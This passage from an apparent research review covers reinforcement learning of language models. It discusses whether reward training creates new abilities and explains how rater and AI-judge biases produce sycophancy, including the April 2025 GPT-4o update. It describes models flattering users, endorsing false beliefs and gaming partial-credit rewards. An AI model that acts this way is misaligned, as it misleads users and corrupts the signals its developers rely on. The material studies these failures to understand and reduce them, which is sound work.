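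A score of zero is harder to interpret because, as with the trivia questions, a correct answer may be too rare to appear in the sample. As Yue and colleagues note, even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. If training makes such an answer common, calling the result a new ability or a very large reweighting of old answers is partly a choice of words. A more practical test is whether reward training makes a problem solvable when the base model couldn't solve it in any realistic number of attempts.

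### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that benchmarks of mixed difficulty can hide new skills, because a base model may already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. They built a task that no model could have seen in pre-training, using 25 small functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated ones. Each function had a meaningless name such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B first learned through SFT what each function does. They then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for predicting the output of two nested functions, such as func_16(func_15(x)). They kept some functions out of reward training for the test.

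Accuracy on three nested functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although training used no more than two. Rewards for single functions had almost no effect on longer chains. SFT on the model's own correct solutions to the two-function problems didn't help much either, and accuracy on three functions never rose above 2.6%. With five functions, the reward-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024, whereas Yue and colleagues found that the lead shrank with more attempts. On problems with one or two functions, it shrank here too.

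Before reward training, most of the model's errors on three-function problems came from ignoring or misreading the nesting, while most of the remaining errors after training were mistakes in applying a single function. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through SFT solved 17% of three-number puzzles, and one that had also received reward training on nested string functions solved 35%. A model with the string training but without the Countdown basics failed completely.

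Before this training, the model could already solve two-function problems if it had enough attempts, so training had successes to reinforce. It reinforced a general procedure that also worked on longer chains, which the model had almost never solved before.

Other experiments show that reward training depends heavily on those first successes. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training on chains of three to five calculations improved accuracy only if SFT had included chains of two, even though the model could do each calculation separately. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues but began reward training directly on chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, even with twice as many samples. After a short round of SFT on combined examples, reward training improved it steadily.

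Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, are more sceptical. In their tests of program writing, reward training preserved the depth of combination that SFT had taught but didn't extend it. A handful of SFT examples was enough if they had no shortcut to the answer, while ten times as much data with shortcuts had no effect. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, perhaps because the tasks differed.

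The problems used in reward training also matter. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with rewards on separate mathematical skills. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute failures like this to a lack of combined problems in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports that explanation. It joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 74% on chains of three problems, compared with 46% after training on the original problems.

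Combining skills still has limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Their success rate rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70% on some new combinations of familiar features, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that in Countdown, models learned solutions that split the work evenly between sub-problems before they learned long, lopsided ones, and that some lopsided forms remained unreliable.

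### The coverage principle

All these results depend partly on the starting model's coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it mathematically. Let π_good be a policy that performs a task well and π_base the pre-trained model. For answers y drawn from π_good, the coverage profile is:

Cov_N = P( π_good(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ≥ N )

Coverage can be measured as the share of good answers that the base model is at least N times less likely to write than an expert is. A lower share means better coverage. Suppose an expert would write a particular proof 10% of the time and the base model would write it 0.05% of the time. The expert is 200 times more likely to write it, so the proof counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

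Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. For reinforcement learning, they note only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary, and that this is less well understood.

Pre-training loss is an imperfect guide to coverage. The loss reflects the average of log(π_good/π_base), while coverage depends on the extreme values, where the base model gives a good answer far too little probability. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the average could keep improving during training while coverage got worse. They also prove that next-token prediction still tends to produce good coverage if the training text covers the task, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss.

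Clay and colleagues tested how much coverage matters with a deliberately simple task, in which models had to produce a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. The reward was positive if the line appeared in the answer and zero otherwise. They trained four Qwen models on this reward, both as released and after SFT that made the line more common. The table shows how often each model produced the line before and after reward training.

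| Model | As released | After SFT on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.0% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |

The starting rates in the middle column come from different models, so other differences between the models could explain the results. The last column makes this unlikely, because all four models learned the line once SFT had made it common enough. When Clay and colleagues used SFT to suppress the line, all four models started at zero and stayed there, including Qwen2 7B, which had gone from 3.5% to 99.9% without the suppression.

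Sampling explains much of this. If a training step draws eight answers to a prompt, a model with a 3.5% success rate will produce at least one success 25% of the time, but a model with a 0.5% success rate only 4% of the time. Even Qwen2 7B made little progress for about 40 steps before its success rate rose quickly.

### Credit for intermediate steps

A sparse reward is all-or-nothing, so a near miss scores the same as nonsense. A dense reward gives partial credit, so training can reinforce progress before the model fully succeeds. For the film line, Clay and colleagues based a dense reward on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the answer into the target. Qwen3 1.7B then produced the exact line 48.8% of the time, compared with 10% under the sparse reward.

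They also tried a problem from AIME 2025, which is to find how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs, and the second is zero for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

For the dense reward, another language model checked each solution for five steps, with later steps earning more credit. The correct answer earned 1, and 118, which comes from counting (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct then solved the problem at these rates:

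| Starting model | Before reward training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| After SFT towards the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| After SFT against the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the sparse reward, the released model stalled from a starting success rate of 3.9%, although Qwen2 7B had learned the film line from 3.5%. Evidently, no single success rate exists above which sparse rewards work. With the dense reward, the released model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from those used in SFT. Clay and colleagues see this as evidence that rewards can teach new reasoning.

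The evidence for that claim is limited. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same problem, so it may partly have learned that 117 was the answer. They also designed the reward around a known solution, so the reward itself supplied much of the missing information. Developers would need similar guidance for thousands of problems, including ones they can't solve themselves.

Dense rewards also failed when the starting rate was zero. After SFT against the correct answer, the model never gave that answer, though its average reward rose to about 0.6. The answer 118 earns exactly 0.6, so the model may have learned to give that near miss instead. Qwen3 8B never produced the film line under either reward. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviours with almost no initial probability, but the behaviours they successfully taught had starting rates of about one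 in 200 or higher.

### Chess from pre-training to rewards

Clay and colleagues changed coverage artificially, whereas Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the pre-training in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They chose chess because a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used SFT to teach them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, they trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct.

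Pre-training loss predicted how well a model would do after reward training. At a fixed amount of reward compute, models with lower loss nearly always solved more puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in strength. Shen and colleagues summarise the relationship as:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pre-training tokens. C is the compute spent on reward training, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. In this formula, each tenfold increase in C adds the same number of points to R. That number was larger for models that had trained on more tokens, so pre-training improved both the level a model reached and how fast it learned from rewards. The formula covers only the range before performance levels off.

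This is compatible with the warning from Chen and colleagues about pre-training loss, because Shen and colleagues measured success on a single attempt, and Chen and colleagues found that loss and coverage predict success about equally well when the number of attempts is small. Shen and colleagues also found similar relationships in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pre-trained mostly on mathematical text, using checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

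The best split of compute between pre-training and reward training depended on the budget. With little compute, it was best to use nearly all of it for pre-training, because rewards achieved little with a weak model. As the budget grew, the share used for reward training in the best runs of the smallest of the four models rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula gives an ideal share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. These budgets are tiny compared with those of commercial models, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages. Extra pre-training often improved pass@16 more than extra reward training did.

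Chess also let the researchers compare the probability of every legal move before and after reward training. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured. These opposite effects help explain why accuracy on one attempt rose while pass@16 changed little for most model sizes.

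The rare correct moves weren't necessarily new to the models, since a move with a 4% chance of being chosen has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 50 attempts. The models' written analysis showed similarly limited improvement, as they considered more alternatives at each point but did not look further ahead, and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

### Why random rewards sometimes work

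If rewards mainly draw out existing abilities, even a meaningless reward might improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that it sometimes does. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-Math 7B at random, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect answer key added 24.1. Most models outside the Qwen family gained little from the random and incorrect rewards or got worse.

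Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before reward training, Qwen2.5-Math 7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. It was correct 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% of the time when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 96%. Shao and colleagues got a 15-point gain without any training by making every answer begin with a sentence that introduced a Python solution. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so strengthening this habit would have harmed that model.

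Shao and colleagues attribute the shift towards code under random rewards to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in each batch. Without clipping, random rewards would favour no answer on average. Common answers receive more rewards than rare ones, but they also receive more penalties, and these cancel out on average because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops its rise. Over many updates, this difference can favour common habits over rare ones. When the researchers removed clipping, the consistent gains disappeared, and different runs improved or got worse by chance.

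Gupta and Joshi describe two competing explanations for the gains. One is that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math 7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains were also much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, and where rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. The other explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the starting model. The argument for it is that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

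The prompts also affect whether random rewards help or harm. Clay and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math 7B improved when they trained it with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. OLMo 3, an open model without Qwen's strong bias towards mathematics, got worse with either kind of prompt. With the 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%. With 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores collapsed on every test.

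Clay and colleagues argue that a narrow set of prompts pushes a model further towards what it already tends to do, which helps only if those tendencies are good. Their explanation assumes that common answers get more reward by chance, so it faces the cancellation problem that Shao and colleagues point out. The narrow set was also a hundred times smaller, so repetition of the prompts could matter as much as their subject. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives more direct evidence that prompts matter. Training OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

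Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any gains they produce must come from abilities the model already had. If a new reward method improves only Qwen models, its reward may therefore have contributed little to the improvement. Correct rewards seem to do more. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen with correct rewards, its use of code rose at first but later fell as its solutions in ordinary language became more accurate.

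### When rewards add new abilities

Rewards are most likely to just sharpen existing skills when a model can already solve most of the training problems given enough attempts. The models that Yue and colleagues tested had mostly trained on standard mathematics and coding problems, which resemble a lot of pre-training text. A model can earn the reward on such problems by making an old method more reliable, so training does little to favor new methods.

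Rewards are more likely to extend a model's abilities when it already has the component skills and the training problems require combining them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reward training gave a model a lead over its starting version that persisted even with many samples, provided the model had first learned the component skills well. When SFT had instead taught it to memorise finished combinations, the starting version caught up by 32 samples.

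The model also has to be able to solve the training problems at least some of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model often samples no correct answer to the problems that most need new reasoning. Easier versions of the problems, partial credit or a little SFT can supply the first successes. With SFT, though, some of the new ability comes from the examples rather than the reward.

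Most of this evidence comes from small models and from training runs that were short by commercial standards. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer runs could take a model beyond its base. Coverage changes during training, so a combination that was once rare can become routine and then form part of something harder. Each step could be within reach of the current policy even if the final result was far beyond the base model.

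## How the judge's biases become the model's habits

Reward training strengthens any feature that tends to come with a high score, whether or not the developer meant to reward it. A program that compares a number with an answer key is unlikely to reward unintended features. Human raters and AI judges are much more likely to do so, because they also respond to tone, length and confidence. The best-studied result is sycophancy, endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else.

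### What raters chose and what reward models scored highly

Early tests of sycophancy mostly had a user state a view and checked whether the model echoed it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in more ordinary situations. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they named the right poet when asked directly.

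Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It was right about 71% of the time on new pairs, roughly as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%.

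The researchers next examined the reward model behind Claude 2, which had been trained on both human and AI judgements. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The reward model scored an answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who compared agreeing answers with explained corrections mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose an agreeing answer, it was probably because they found it persuasive rather than flattering.

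Sharma and colleagues made this test deliberately hard by sampling 4,096 agreeing answers to each prompt and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, so ordinary agreement would be less convincing. The 95% figure may also reflect a preference for a full answer over a flat denial.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a misattribution. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

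### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

A rater who picks the more agreeable answer may be right to do so, because users are often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They had a language model grade each answer's agreement with the user from 0 to 6 and judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

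They applied this grader to three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is the crowdworker collection that Sharma and colleagues had used. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users on answers from competing models. Community Alignment, built to study differences in values, has annotators from five countries. The table shows how often the answer that people preferred was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

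| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement that was warranted. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters therefore don't share a general preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may pick whatever they personally like, while the design of Community Alignment may lead annotators to think more about values.

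These results weaken the simplest account of sycophancy, that people like agreement and models learn to provide it. But a reward model could still learn from many valid claims that people tend to prefer responses that agree, and then favor agreement with false claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it, because they trained no models on the three datasets.

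Even a modest preference could have a large effect. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 0.35. If a reward model gave agreement the same advantage on false claims, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 35.

### The covariance formula

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. Let g(x,y) be any measurement of an answer, such as its length in words, or 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, so the average of g after training is:

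E_π*[g] = E_base[ g · exp(r/β) ] / Z

Since Z is the starting model's average of exp(r/β), subtracting the starting average of g leaves a covariance:

E_π*[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of the reward, which is the inverse of the KL weight. Here β is the KL weight itself, so their exp(βr) becomes exp(r/β).

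The Great Wall example gives a check. The starting model agrees with the false claim 20% of the time. At β = 1, the factor for agreement is 7.39 and Z is 2.79. The average of the product is 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, and the product of the averages is 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.56. The difference is 0.92, and dividing it by 2.79 gives 0.33, which matches the rise in agreement from 0.20 to 0.53.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula splits into parts that are easier to interpret:

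Change = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting probability of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over corrections. In the example, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 1.64. Agreement rises when m₁ is greater than m₀ and falls when it is smaller.

The product p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes, hardly shifts. This holds under moderate pressure, but a small enough β can shift even a confident model. The next table keeps the example's rewards and its ratio of blunt to kind corrections, and changes only how often the model agrees at the start.

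| Agreement at the start | At β = 1 | At β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 97% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 12% |

At β = 1, the model that starts at 1% agreement gains only three percentage points, although its rate more than quadruples. At β = 0.25, the same model agrees more often than not. In real training, a model that almost never agrees would also sample few agreeing answers to reinforce, which offers some extra protection.

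When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes simpler still:

Change ≈ p · (1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / β

Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap. In the example, agreement scores 2 and corrections average 0.375, so the gap is 1.625. At β = 10, the approximation gives a rise of 0.026, and the exact figure is 0.027.

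When optimisation is stronger (lower β), a few very high scores can matter more than the mean. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 10. Agreement then has the lower mean score, and at β = 10 its share of answers falls from 20% to 19%. At β = 1 its share rises to 95%, and nearly all of those agreeing answers are ones that score 10. A developer who tested only light optimisation would wrongly conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

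### How rater bias produces the gap

Score gaps in the Bradley-Terry model are log-odds, which links the mean reward gap directly to raters' choices. Averaging over all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction gives:

Mean reward gap = average of log( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correction wins) )

The average weights each answer by how often the starting model gives it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't contribute. In the Great Wall example, agreement beats the blunt correction 88% of the time (log-odds of 2) and the kind one 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). Five eighths of the corrections are blunt, so the average log-odds are 1.625, the same gap as before.

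Because the formula averages log-odds and not wins, a few near-unanimous rejections can outweigh many mild preferences, so a majority for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 60% of votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where it is absurd. Agreeing answers then get 54% of votes overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09.

Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and Shapira and colleagues give a bound for that case. If all the win probabilities, real and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are wrong by ε on average, then:

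Mean reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the last term is 0.22. If raters preferred the agreeing response 56% of the time in every pair, their bias would be just large enough to guarantee a positive gap. This assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such a bias. Raters may favour answers that seem supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also favour answers that match their own beliefs, which would make the problem worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The researchers conjecture that having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would produce less sycophantic models. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on their own conversations, there is a large preference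 for agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged a right answer from the model. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged a right answer than when the user suggested a wrong one.

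They then checked whether the gap predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, using answers from a different model so that the split didn't depend on the model being tested. With best-of-N, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers, so the test mostly confirms that a gap found in instructed answers carries over to answers the model gives without those instructions. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where the only comparison found that a checkpoint trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT version across the full set of prompts. Sycophancy could rise even though corrections scored higher on most prompts, because the size of each shift depends on the starting probabilities and the highest scores as well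 as the sign of the average gap.

The covariance formula compares the starting model with an ideal end point, so it doesn't show how traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which is meant to measure the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could then test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports verifying the framework empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines.

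### A penalty for agreement

Cleaning every rater bias out of the data is often impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they subtract a penalty from every answer that agrees:

r_corrected = r − λ · A, where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise

They looked for the policy closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, in KL divergence, that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. Exactly one policy meets this description, and training reaches it with a penalty of:

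λ = max{ 0, β · log(m₁ / m₀) }

In the Great Wall example at β = 1, λ is log(7.39/1.64), or 1.50, which lowers the reward for agreement from 2 to 0.50.

| Answer | Starting model | Trained at β = 1 | Trained at β = 1 with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects bluntly | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Corrects kindly | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Agrees | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The penalty removes the incentive to agree but keeps the incentive to be kind. Stronger optimisation now helps. At β = 0.5, with λ recalculated, the kind correction reaches 0.65, but agreement stays at 20% because the method only stops sycophancy from increasing. A developer would need a larger penalty to reduce sycophancy below the starting model's level.

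Calculating λ for each prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all false beliefs. They did not train a model with either version. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found that best-of-N then gave less sycophantic answers. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder ones do.

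The weak point is the agreement detector, which supplies A. The detector could be a language model, a small classifier or a probe that reads the network's internal activity. Each can miss agreement conveyed through framing or omission, such as listing only the evidence on the user's side. Training then rewards answers that agree in ways the detector misses, just as it exploits errors in a reward model. The grader built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues disagreed with expert labels on 7% of 99 held-out examples, and optimising against a similar detector would favour the kinds of answers it misjudges. The method also needs to identify which beliefs are false, or it will penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right.

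### Agreement in an AI judge's instructions

An AI judge avoids the biases of human raters only if its instructions don't introduce similar ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric gave credit to answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

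The researchers chose 20 values especially likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO twice, once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with a rubric for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The average gap between the values and their opposites grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and nearly 3 at the end. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

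All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect was small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. The gap was still widening when training stopped, and commercial runs can last much longer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. So an AI judge can teach a model to agree too readily, but a rubric about being pleasant doesn't always have this effect.

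### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

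OpenAI published a first explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Besides adding users' ratings to the reward, the update changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI blamed the problem on their combined effect on the main reward signal.

The mean reward gap helps explain how this could happen. When a reward is a weighted average of several signals, its gap is the weighted average of their gaps. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with false beliefs 1 point below correction, and user ratings score it 2 points above. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.4, and training reduces sycophancy. At 40%, the gap is +0.2, and training increases it. Several small changes could together make the gap positive even if each alone would leave it negative. OpenAI didn't publish the weights in its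 reward, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism it described.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

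The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If such ratings favour agreeable answers, a model trained on them will tend to do well in a trial that also uses them. The expert testers didn't rely on those ratings, which may be why only they gave a warning.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let personality or honesty problems block a release even when it can't measure them precisely, and to test future updates with volunteers first. In its first account, it also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would address users' habit of rating answers before acting on them, though long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure and is harder to trace to a single answer.

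Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested this by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference. Information about the user can therefore change how sycophantic a model is without further training, but the wide range suggests that training can make models much less sensitive to it.

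### Length, overconfidence and sameness

The covariance formula applies to any trait of an answer, and length is the easiest to measure. Raters often have good reason to prefer longer answers, which may cover more of the question, but a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Suppose a model writes equally good answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, each a third of the time, and the reward model adds half a point per hundred words. The average answer grows from 200 words to 232 at β = 1 and 285 at β = 0.25, with no gain in quality.

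Mahmoud and colleagues saw a related effect in 2026, when training with medical rubrics made answers less concise. Developers can subtract a penalty for each word from the reward, as with the agreement penalty. A word count is much harder to game than an agreement detector, but it penalizes the words in a necessary warning as much as those in a repeated sentence.

Overconfidence can arise when a judge can't check a claim and relies on how sure the answer sounds. The crowdworkers who had to evaluate persuasive falsehoods without looking anything up were in this position. AI judges can have the same weakness. Of the 50 values that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found most strongly led a judge to favour sycophantic answers, 76% also involved a preference for overconfident answers. These were the worst of 3,602 values, so the figure doesn't describe AI judges in general.

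Rewards for correct answers can also encourage overconfidence, as in the trivia experiment, where a wrong guess scored no lower than "I don't know". A penalty for errors discourages such guesses. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 3. This method needs a reliable answer key, so it helps little with advice or opinion, where a judge can assess only the wording.

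A model's answers can become more alike even when the judge is unbiased, because maximising any reward favours the highest-scoring answer. One measure of this sameness is the chance that two users who send the same prompt get the same kind of answer. In the Great Wall example, this chance is 38% at the start, 33% at β = 2, 40% at β = 1 and 67% at β = 0.5. Light optimisation (β = 2) makes the answers slightly more varied because it reduces the share of blunt corrections, which are the most common answer at the start. Stronger optimisation then makes most answers agree with the user.

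A judge makes the problem worse when it ranks equally acceptable answers. A dataset with a single winner per prompt would do this for most of the Malaysian prompts that Chua and colleagues studied in 2026. Giving acceptable answers equal scores is a more direct remedy than a stronger KL penalty, because the ideal policy then keeps those answers in their original proportions. In practice, sampling can still favour whichever answer comes up more often early in training, so equal scores allow variety but don't guarantee it.

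## How a rewarded trait spreads beyond its training task

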